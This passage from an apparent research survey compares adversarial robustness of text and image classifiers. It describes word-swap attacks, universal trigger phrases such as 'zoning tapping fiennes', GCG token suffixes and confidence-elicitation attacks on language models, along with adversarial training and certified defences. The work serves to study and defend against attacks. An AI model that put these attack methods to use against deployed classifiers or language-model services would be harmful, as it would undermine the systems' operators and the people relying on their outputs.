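Here y′ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and d is any distance that suits the data. It can combine several measurements, each with its own limit in γ. If d is the largest change to a pixel, this is the usual image definition. For text, Kuleshov and colleagues use two measurements:

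- The distance in meaning is the distance between the two texts' average word embeddings, taken from a counter-fitted table.
- The distance in style is |log P(x′) − log P(x)|, where P is the probability that a simple language model assigns to a text.

The limit on style is 2 for reviews, so an altered review can be at most e² (about 7.4) times less probable than the original. There is no limit on style for spam, because real spam is often ungrammatical.

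The budgets share a formula but can't be compared directly, because there is no way to convert a difference in log-probability into brightness levels. Human judgement is a more promising common scale. Kuleshov and colleagues asked people to label 100 Yelp reviews before and after the attack, and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. In a separate test with 500 altered reviews, people rated 57% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity to the original. One published example changes the "second worst" Thai food to the "second largest" and "chewy" meat to "succulent". A change of eight brightness levels would hardly affect how people label a photograph, so the Yelp attacker probably had the larger budget.

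### Six text attacks at the same strength

Another approach is to fix the attack's strength and measure how much it damages the text. *Elephant in the Room* did this for six attacks on sentiment classifiers, adjusting each one until the classifier's accuracy reached roughly the same level. It used three levels for each dataset, about 90%, 80% and 70% on Yelp, and 60%, 50% and 30% on Rotten Tomatoes, where the classifier was weaker to begin with.

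Three of the attacks, FGM, FGVM and DeepFool, are image methods that change the word embeddings and then round them to real words. The other three are HotFlip, TYC and TextFooler.

The image methods did badly. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, FGM lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 96.8% to 93.0%, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original wording, was only 34.6 out of 100. HotFlip lowered accuracy to 92.5% with a BLEU score of 92.6. At the strongest attack level, all three image methods had BLEU scores below 5, so almost none of the original wording was left. A researcher who had tried only these methods might have concluded that the LSTM was hard to fool, when in fact the attacks were poor.

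Crowd workers who had passed a ten-question quiz then rated the three word-replacement attacks, seeing 50 examples per attack at the weakest and strongest settings. On the short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases. HotFlip's were poor, despite a BLEU score of 80 at the strongest setting. Meaning ratings agreed better with sentence-embedding similarity than with BLEU, and fluency ratings agreed well with the XLNet score. On the automatic measures, every attack produced worse text at stronger settings. Comparing a text classifier with an image classifier by accuracy under attack is therefore valid only if the attacked text keeps its quality and its label.

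### One changed word in film and restaurant reviews

Results can differ as much between two sentiment datasets as between text and images. The next table shows results from *Elephant in the Room* for attacks that could change one word per review, all against an LSTM with attention.

| Dataset | Average length | Training reviews | Unchanged | TextFooler | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 22 words | 8,000 | 78.8% | 49.9% | 30.1% |
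| Yelp, up to 50 tokens | 34 words | 407,000 | 96.8% | 86.5% | 92.5% |
| Yelp, up to 200 tokens | 82 words | 2 million | 97.9% | 93.8% | 90.8% |

HotFlip fooled the classifier on 62% of the film sentences it had labelled correctly, but on only 4% of the shorter restaurant reviews. *Elephant in the Room* suggests that part of the reason may be polarity words, such as "awesome" and "awful". Restaurant reviewers tend to use them, so a classifier can often decide from the vocabulary alone. Film critics describe more, and their opinion can be ambiguous.

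Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and adds up the scores. A restaurant review with "awesome" (+3), "delicious" (+3) and "friendly" (+2) totals +8. If an attacker replaces "awesome" with a synonym that scores +1, the total is still +6. A sentence from a film review may total only +0.5, and the same loss of two points would make it negative.

There is some evidence that sentiment classifiers depend on polarity words. The LSTM in the benchmark gave high attention weights to words such as "awesome" and "disappointed". *MINIMAL* (2021) uses a trained model, without any reviews, to find words the model associates with each class. For classifiers trained on SST, these words closely matched the sentiment of the class.

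Polarity words may not explain the gap between the datasets, because the datasets also differ in text length and training size. One word is about 5% of an average film sentence but 1% of a longer Yelp review. *Elephant in the Room* found that HotFlip and TextFooler damaged the text less on longer Yelp reviews, and attributed this to having more words to choose from. It also found that TYC was less effective against classifiers with more training data. But the dataset of longer reviews also had five times as much training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of training size. Training a classifier on 8,000 Yelp reviews of about 22 words would help separate them.

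Kuleshov and colleagues have a theory of why training size might matter. In a small dataset, some neutral words will by chance appear more often in positive reviews. If "definitely" does and "certainly" doesn't, an attacker can swap one for the other and shift the prediction without changing the meaning. They call these words spurious tokens, and estimate that the expected number is at least

V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)),  where  σ² = (1/D) · (1/p − 1)

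In this formula, V is the number of neutral words in the vocabulary, D is the number of words in the training data, and p is the highest probability of any one neutral word. γ is how strongly a word must lean towards a class to count, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two classes. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z.

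Suppose 10,000 neutral words each make up one in 20,000 words of text, and a word counts as spurious if it appears at least twice as often in positive reviews, so γ = log 2 = 0.69. The Rotten Tomatoes training set has about 176,000 words, which gives σ = 0.34 and about 200 spurious tokens. The shorter Yelp reviews contain about 13.8 million words, which gives σ = 0.04 and almost no spurious tokens.

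Real vocabularies are less tidy, since a larger dataset also adds new rare words. The theory also can't be the whole explanation, because Kuleshov and colleagues trained their own Yelp classifiers on about 560,000 reviews, and greedy search still reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 33.2%. They give other reasons why neutral-looking words may lean towards one class, such as double meanings. For example, "awfully" can strengthen either praise or criticism.

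The Yelp results also show how much the limit on changed words matters. Changing one word rarely fooled the benchmark's LSTM, while changing about 10% of the words fooled Kuleshov and colleagues' LSTM on most reviews. A classifier that depends on polarity words is safe while enough of them remain, but vulnerable when a review contains only one. Replacing that word can also change the opinion itself. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which attacks a BERT classifier for Twitter posts, gives the example of replacing "expensive" with "cheap". The benchmark's attacks reversed the sentiment most noticeably on short Yelp reviews, so some of the small loss of accuracy there probably came from the classifier correctly labelling a changed opinion.

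### Trigger phrases and universal image perturbations

A universal attack makes the same change to every input. These attacks allow a closer comparison between sentiment and image models because researchers developed the text version from the image version.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes a classifier's label for most pictures x:

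f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most x,  with the size of v below a fixed limit

The algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of pictures. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern and projects the result back within the size limit. It repeats this until the pattern works on enough pictures.

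Patterns that altered each pixel by at most ten brightness levels changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 photographs that weren't used to make them, depending on the network. The six networks tested were trained on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. For one network, a pattern made from only 500 photographs changed more than 30% of the labels.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to text by searching for a short phrase to put in front of any input. They started by putting "the the the" in front of a batch of positive SST reviews. At each trigger position, they averaged the gradient over the batch and used HotFlip's estimate and beam search to pick better words. They excluded a list of sentiment words because adding "awful" to positive reviews would prove little.

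The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews it found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

The image attack appears stronger, but the reported figures measure different things. The image attack changed up to 93.7% of labels, whereas the first trigger fooled the LSTM on 66% of the positive reviews it had labelled correctly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every changed label, even if the network had already misclassified the picture or the label only changed from one breed of dog to another.

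The number of classes matters more. A trigger that made a classifier label every review negative would still leave it with 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, whereas a pattern that made an image network assign every photograph to one of 1,000 equally common classes would leave it with 0.1%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues came close to this with patterns that pushed most pictures towards a few dominant labels. The two attacks may work in much the same way, but accuracy can fall much further when there are more classes. Wallace and colleagues avoid the 50% floor by testing each trigger only on the class it attacks, so their results describe an attacker who already knows the correct label.

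Changes to text are easier to notice than changes to images. A change of ten brightness levels in an image is hard to see, but any reader will notice "zoning tapping fiennes" at the start of a review. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) tried to produce more natural phrases. Its trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%, while a trigger made by Wallace and colleagues' method reduced it to 15.5%. Human judges found the new triggers more natural. However, "accident" and "empty" have rather negative associations, although neither was on the list of banned words.

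*Universal Adversarial Triggers* dropped the ban on sentiment words altogether. The table shows the effect of several triggers on positive SST reviews.

| How the researchers chose the trigger | Trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | — | 91.0% |
| By hand | "bad bad bad" | 37.8% |
| Best of a random sample | "pointless sooooo lifeless" | 11.3% |
| Gradient search | "sucks lifeless lifeless" | 8.6% |

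An attacker who has polarity words gains little from the gradient, and a person can lower the classifier's accuracy considerably without a computer. The paper's own method adds grammar rules and finds phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A reader could reasonably call a review negative or mixed if that phrase came before a compliment. The low accuracies therefore confirm that the classifier depends on polarity words, but they don't measure how often it is wrong. The phrase didn't fool the classifier on some mixed reviews, including one that called a film "frustrating and still oddly likable". The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to give more weight to whatever follows "but" or "still".

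### Discrete inputs with exact synonyms

Kuleshov and colleagues also attacked DNA classifiers, a case where inputs are discrete but the attacker has perfect synonyms. A gene is a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Cells read it in groups of three letters, called codons, and several codons can stand for the same building block of a protein. An attacker who swaps one of these codons for another changes the gene's letters but not the protein it describes.

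The classifiers had to tell real mouse gene segments from copies with half their letters randomly changed. By changing 9% to 10% of the letters, greedy search reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% and a CNN's from 90.8% to 8.0%. The task is artificial, but these results are about as bad as those for undefended image classifiers, so discrete inputs evidently don't protect a classifier by themselves.

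Image models are easier to fool than sentiment models if the attacker may only make changes that certainly preserve the label, because a photograph allows far more such changes than a review. English has few exact synonyms, which limits an attacker who must preserve a review's meaning. If the attacker may also use visible or imperfect replacements, sentiment models can lose most of their accuracy too, and their apparent advantage over image models largely disappears.

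The choice of network explains less. By changing one word, HotFlip lowered a CNN's accuracy on short Yelp reviews by 13 points, compared with 4 for the LSTMs. *Elephant in the Room* concludes that CNNs are more vulnerable and notes that they are also the main type of network for images. But the same CNN resisted TextFooler better than the LSTMs did. In Kuleshov and colleagues' tests, the word-level CNN and the LSTM were about equally vulnerable on Yelp, and the CNN was clearly more robust on spam. Even naive Bayes, which adds up word statistics and has no neural network, fell from 88.0% to 44.5% accuracy on Yelp.

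### Language models as sentiment classifiers

A general language model prompted to label reviews hasn't been trained on one particular labelled dataset, so it should be less exposed to that dataset's chance word associations. Liu and colleagues' SEP-Attack succeeded less often against language models than against BERT on Yelp reviews. However, they prepared the attack's examples on surrogate models trained for the same dataset, so the lower success rates may reflect imperfect transfer rather than better resistance.

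*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacks language models directly. Many services return only the model's answer, so the attacker prompts the model to state its confidence and uses the reply in place of a score. In one example, replacing two words turned a positive prediction negative. Other replacements had raised the probability of the wrong label without changing the answer, an increase that an attacker who saw only labels would have missed.

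The attack succeeded more often when it could replace more words and choose from more synonyms, provided the text was long enough. The effect was greatest on AG News, which had the longest texts in the test. The success rate of attacks on language models therefore depends on how many words can be replaced and how long the text is, as it does for older classifiers.

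## Moving adversarial training from images to text

Developers can defend a classifier by training it on adversarial examples with their original labels. This is the standard defence for image models, and it helped Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keep part of its accuracy under PGD. Xu and colleagues used a version of it for their jointly trained sentiment classifier. However, the image method depends on assumptions that are hard to meet for text.

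### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low loss after an attacker has changed each example in the worst permitted way:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in P(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

θ is the weights, P(x) is the perturbation set, L is the loss, and the average covers all training examples (x, y). The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum the developer. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.05 on a picture and 3.00 on its worst permitted version, while another has 0.20 and 0.50. The first set is better by the ordinary training objective, but the second is better by the adversarial one.

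For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Ordinary training runs the network forwards and backwards once per batch, and each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) estimate in *FreeLB* that this increases running time by about an order of magnitude.

The method makes three assumptions:

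1. The perturbation set contains the changes that attackers will make.
2. A cheap search can find a change that is close to the worst one in the set.
3. Every input in the set has the same correct label as the original.

For images, PGD usually satisfies the second assumption, and a small ε satisfies the third. The first holds mainly by convention. A real attacker could rotate a picture or paste something onto it, but researchers have agreed to test defences within a given ε, so developers know which perturbations to train on.

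Text researchers have no agreed list of allowed replacements, and each attack uses its own. On AG News, Li and colleagues tested three defences that train on synonyms, first with a different synonym list from the attacker's and then with the same one. Sharing the list raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. The lower figures are more realistic because a developer can't normally see the attacker's list.

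The search is also slow. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, timed TextFooler at 17,268 seconds for 1,000 IMDb reviews. At that speed, attacking their 20,000 training reviews once would take four days, and the image method repeats its attack on every pass through the data.

The third assumption fails whenever a replacement changes the sentiment. If "The soup was good" becomes "The soup was tolerable" and keeps its positive label, the classifier trains on a doubtful label.

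Researchers have adapted adversarial training to text by changing either the embeddings or the words themselves. Changing the embeddings makes the search fast but produces points that don't represent words. Replacing words takes much longer, but the classifier then trains on texts an attacker could submit.

### Training on changed embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, changed all the embeddings of a review together by

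r = ε · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings and ‖g‖ is its length. The result is a step of length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average and spread. Otherwise the network could have made the step harmless by learning very large embeddings.

Miyato and colleagues wanted to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text. They did not intend this as a defence, since the changed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. In a variant called virtual adversarial training, the network learns to give the same probabilities before and after the change. This needs no labels, so the network can also train on unlabelled reviews. It lowered the error rate of an LSTM on IMDb from 7.39% to 5.91%. Similar changes in random directions helped less than adversarial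 ones in every comparison, so the direction matters.

FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, starts with a small random change to the text's embeddings and adjusts it over several steps per batch. Each backward pass computes two gradients, one for the embeddings and one for the weights. FreeLB uses the embedding gradient to adjust the change so that it increases the loss, and it stores the weight gradient. After the last step, it updates the weights once, using the average of the stored gradients. Standard PGD training computes similar information at each step but uses only the final point. FreeLB therefore trains on several changed versions of each text with about as much computation as one PGD search.

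Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can reach embeddings that no text produces. This is true only if the distance limit is large enough to include the replacement words' embeddings. With a very small limit, training covers a region around each word that contains no other word.

### Training on real replacements

Adding adversarial texts to the training data is an old idea, but most earlier studies tested the resulting model only against the attack used in training. Yoo and Qi designed a faster attack, A2T, so that they could train on actual word replacements and test the model against several other attacks.

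TextFooler ranks words by importance using one query per word, while A2T gets all the importance scores from a single backward pass by summing the absolute values of the gradient at each word's embedding. A2T then goes through the words in order of importance, trying replacements that have the same part of speech and are neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding table. The gradient-based ranking alone cut the time for 1,000 reviews from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds. Replacing TextFooler's sentence encoder with a smaller one cut it to 5,988 seconds.

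Even this attack is too slow to run on every batch. Yoo and Qi train normally for one pass through the data, then make new adversarial examples before each of three further passes. They aim to make 20% as many examples as there are in the training set, and found that making more did not reliably improve robustness. The weights change during each pass, so later batches contain examples aimed at an older version of the classifier. PGD training for images avoids this problem by attacking the current weights on every batch.

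### One training step on the same review

The review "The soup was good." and the two-dimensional embeddings from the earlier rounding example are enough to compare the methods. Suppose that only the last word matters and that the classifier computes the score

s = 2e₁ − 4e₂ − 0.1

where e₁ and e₂ are the word's two coordinates. The probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^−s). For "good", at (1.0, 0.2), the score is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.5, 1.0), as before.

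The embedding method with ε = 0.2 moves the point to (0.91, 0.38), where the probability of "positive" is 0.55. No word has this embedding. The substitution method replaces "good" with "decent", at (0.7, 0.4), and the probability drops to 0.43, so the classifier makes a mistake. The similarity check rules out "ginkgo".

Each method then adds the loss on its changed version to the loss on the original and adjusts the classifier's three numbers to reduce the total. The table shows the probability of "positive" after one update with a step size of 0.3.

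| | "good" | Changed embedding | "decent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| After the embedding step | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| After the substitution step | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Both updates correct the mistake on "decent", although the embedding method never used that word. The embedding method helps here because "decent" lies in roughly the direction of the harmful change. But a real network has hundreds of dimensions per word and a curved loss, so a synonym may lie in a direction the embedding method never uses.

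The substitution method took much more computation than the embedding method, which needed one extra pass through the network. The substitution method also had to look up candidates, check each one and run the classifier on those that passed.

### Accuracy on unchanged text

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy fell by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. For text, accuracy often stays the same or rises. Their adversarial training method, FreeLB, raised a BERT model's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, although accuracy on the SST-2 sentiment task rose only from 93.5% to 93.6%.

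Yoo and Qi also found small gains with A2T. A variant takes its replacements from BERT's suggestions instead of the counter-fitted table. These are the results for BERT classifiers:

| Training | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% |
| A2T | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% |
| A2T with BERT's suggestions | 93.05% | 83.80% | 95.85% |

The gain on Rotten Tomatoes amounts to about two sentences in a test set of 1,000, so it could easily be chance. The same classifier scored 88.45% on Yelp reviews, lower than an ordinary classifier's 90.60%. The losses in the last row are larger and appear on all three datasets. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's suggestions often change the meaning. If so, the classifier was trained with wrong labels, which would explain the lower accuracy.

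The contrast with images may also come from how demanding the training is. With an ε of eight brightness levels, an attacker can defeat an ordinary image classifier completely, so resisting every change within that limit is hard. FreeLB usually perturbs each embedding only within a tiny region. When Li and colleagues widened that region from 0.1 to 1 on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 36.1% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.9%. Clean accuracy was still above the 94.5% of ordinary training, but the drop suggests that text classifiers face a similar trade-off when training is more demanding.

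### Protection against other word-swapping attacks

Training with A2T protects a classifier much better against A2T than against most other attacks. The table shows attack success rates on BERT before and after Yoo and Qi's training.

| Attack | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
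| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

On IMDb, the protection carried over to every attack, including PWWS and PSO, which take their replacements from different sources. On Rotten Tomatoes, it did little against TextFooler, BAE or PWWS. That dataset has only about 8,500 training sentences, which limits how many adversarial examples the classifier can learn from.

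Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained classifier on old examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT classifier. On IMDb, it classified 94% of the old TextFooler examples correctly, but a new TextFooler attack on it succeeded 66% of the time. On Rotten Tomatoes, it classified 58% of the old examples correctly, but the new attack succeeded 91% of the time. A developer who tested only on old examples would greatly overestimate the defence.

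Some of the improvement doesn't depend on adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi trained other classifiers on ordinary paraphrases, made by translating reviews into German and back. On IMDb, this reduced the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%. Training on A2T's adversarial examples still protected far better against that attack, but studies that compare adversarial training only with no extra data overstate how much the adversarial examples themselves help.

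### Eleven defences under one protocol

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT under the same limits on the attacker. They ran new attacks against each defence on 1,000 test texts. The table gives accuracy on IMDb for an undefended BERT classifier and five of the defences. Data augmentation here means adding adversarial texts to the training data, and SAFER trains on random synonym replacements.

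| Defence | What it changes | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | Words | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| SAFER | Words | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| PGD | Embeddings | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | Embeddings | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | Embeddings | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

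FreeLB's large benefit is surprising, since the points it trains on are not words and Zhu and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Li and colleagues' own version, FreeLB++, removes the fixed distance limit ε and takes more steps, 10 on IMDb and 30 on AG News. Each step has a set length α, so the number of steps now limits the change, to at most about tα after t steps.

Li and colleagues think the wider search helps because it explores more of the embedding space. In the soup example, "decent" is 0.36 from "good", so a search limited to 0.2 would never reach it. But the search can be too wide. On AG News, accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 steps and then fell, probably because the changed texts no longer resembled the originals.

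The results favour training on embeddings over simple augmentation, but not in every case. On AG News, augmentation left 38.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 31.6% for FreeLB. FreeLB++ reached 51.5% under TextFooler but only 41.8% under BERT-ATTACK, slightly worse than both augmentation and FreeLB. Li and colleagues also tuned FreeLB++ for this benchmark but kept the other methods' settings from their original papers, so some of those methods might have done better with similar tuning.

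No method came close to solving the problem. Even the best one lost more than half its accuracy on IMDb when attackers could change at most a tenth of the words.

### When training hides a real change of meaning

A classifier that learns to ignore synonym swaps may also learn to ignore swaps that matter. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested this with two attacks. The synonym attack is meant to change the classifier's answer without changing the correct one. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the classifier keeps its original answer.

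The main test used natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows attack success rates for BERT, where lower is better. The last row shows the paper's own method.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
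| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER protected best against synonym attacks and worst against antonym attacks. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the damage. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, SAFER raised the antonym attack's success rate from 55.9% to 67.2%. The same pattern appeared in recognising duplicate questions.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between distance and meaning. If an antonym is closer to the original word than some synonyms are, a classifier that treats every word within the synonyms' distance alike will ignore the antonym too. Their replacements came from ordinary GloVe embeddings, which can place opposites side by side and may have made the problem worse. A2T, which uses counter-fitted embeddings, left the antonym results in the table almost unchanged and improved them for BERT on duplicate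 questions, from 44.9% to 36.3%. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on the replacements and the strength of the training.

The balanced method pulls a text's representation towards its synonym version and pushes it away from its antonym version. It adds the loss

max(0, d(x, synonym version) + m − d(x, antonym version))

where d is distance inside the classifier and m is the gap that the developer wants. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.3 and m is 1, the loss is 0.9, and training can reduce it by moving the antonym version further away. The method greatly improved the antonym results but gave up much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. The training and the test both took antonyms from WordNet, so the gain may not extend to other changes of meaning.

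Chen and colleagues did not test sentiment classifiers. The risk is plausible for them because polarity words determine the labels of many reviews. But a sentiment classifier is also trained on thousands of reviews in which "great" and "awful" appear under opposite labels, which should help it distinguish the two words. The size of the effect is unknown until someone runs the antonym test on reviews.

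### Larger models need fewer examples and more computing

The models in these studies are small by current standards. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models resist attacks better. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights into classifiers for six tasks, including IMDb sentiment and spam detection. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. The tokens don't need to make sense, and GCG improves them one at a time using gradients, much as HotFlip does.

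Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On IMDb, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which has nearly 12 billion weights. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was more vulnerable than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of these and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but each round required more computing, and the total was also higher. Accuracy on unchanged texts usually stayed the same or improved.

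The protection carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text without using the model's gradients. When the attacker put the added tokens near, but not at, the end of the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. The classifiers had apparently learned something about where the attack appears as well as what it looks like.

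Attackers still had the advantage at every model size. When the developer doubled the computing spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the effort. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. They are extrapolating from two model families released by 2024, and from attacks that add tokens instead of replacing words.

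### Word changes and inserted text

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares protection across very different attacks. It studies models that score texts, such as rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Three of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises. The table shows attack success rates for rerankers.

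| Training | Simple character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| HotFlip examples | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Changed embeddings | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

The success rates for edits are high partly because the attacker could make up to 512 edits. HotFlip training raised the average number of edits needed by a HotFlip attack from 62 to 178, which is a larger improvement than the success rates suggest. But it did nothing against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text didn't help against edits. In reward models, however, which score the answers of other language models, training on inserted text also gave some protection against edits.

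Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, and the rerankers also became slightly better at their ordinary task. Rerankers don't classify sentiment, but the result suggests that a sentiment classifier trained only on synonym swaps may remain vulnerable to trigger phrases, which are inserted into the text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* trained an SST classifier on the triggers themselves, which raised its accuracy on negative reviews under attack from 12% to 48%.

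### The parts of the image method that work for text

The min-max objective works for text unchanged because it doesn't require the inputs to be pixels. Repeatedly attacking the current model also works, and Howe and colleagues' results show that it can be very effective when the developer knows the type of attack and has enough compute for the search.

The small fixed ε used for images does not carry over to text. If training on perturbed embeddings is to protect against word swaps, the region around each word has to be large enough to reach real replacements but small enough to exclude words with the opposite meaning. No single distance guarantees both. Counter-fitted embeddings, which move antonyms apart, may make a suitable distance easier to find. Training on real word replacements avoids this problem only if the replacements keep the label, which the developer has to check on a sample.

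Image researchers can train and test within the same ε because they have agreed on which changes to allow. Testing a text classifier on the same kinds of changes it was trained on mostly measures how well it has learned one attack. A developer also needs to run new attacks with other synonym lists and with inserted text, and to check that the classifier still changes its answer when "good" becomes "awful". Even a classifier that passes all these tests may fail on a word replacement that none of the attacks included.

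## Guarantees, input cleaning and hidden defences

Testing a classifier with attacks can't rule out a harmful replacement that nobody tried. Certified robustness is a proof that no text in the perturbation set changes the prediction, so it covers untried replacements in that set too. Researchers have adapted two kinds of proof, interval bounds and randomised smoothing, from images to text. They have also borrowed the defence of cleaning an input before classifying it, which usually comes without a proof and has often failed on images once attackers knew about it.

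### A box around each word's synonyms

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace every word in an IMDb review with any of up to eight similar words. The median review then has 10³¹ possible versions, too many to check one by one, so Jia and colleagues calculate lower and upper limits on the classifier's score that hold for all of them. Their method, interval bound propagation, was first used on images, where each pixel already has a permitted range. Words have no such range, so the method uses the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and its replacements.

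Suppose the last word of "The soup was good." may be "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "decent" at (0.7, 0.4) or "fine" at (0.9, 0.5). The box runs from 0.7 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. Let the classifier compute the score

s = 2e₁ − 2e₂ − 0.5

and label the review positive if s is above zero. The lowest score in the box combines the smallest e₁ with the largest e₂, which gives 1.4 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.1. The highest is 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. Since the range includes negative scores, the method can't certify the review.

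The three words score 1.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so all of them are safe. The score of −0.1 comes from the corner (0.7, 0.5), which isn't a word. Interval bounds can fail to certify a robust review, but any certificate they give is valid.

The ranges for one layer's outputs become the ranges for the next layer's inputs. The lowest result of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. Jia and colleagues added rules for LSTMs and attention. For example, an LSTM gate multiplies two numbers, so they multiply the ends of the two ranges in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest products.

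They also train the classifier to make these ranges narrow. The training loss is

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper limit on the loss)

where κ sets the weight of the guarantee. Training starts with κ at zero and each box shrunk to a single point, then gradually raises κ and expands the boxes to full size. An extra layer adjusts the embeddings before Jia and colleagues draw the boxes, so that the network can learn to arrange synonyms in a way that a box fits closely.

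The table shows accuracy under attack on film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Augmentation means adding altered texts to the training data.

| Training | IMDb | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| Augmentation | 35% | 71% |
| Interval bounds | 75% | 75% |

Interval training beat augmentation by 40 points on IMDb but by only four on SNLI. Text length probably explains much of the difference. In SNLI the attacker could change only one of two short sentences, so there were far fewer combinations for augmentation to miss. The figures come from a search that can miss harmful replacements, so the share of texts with a certificate can't be higher and may be lower.

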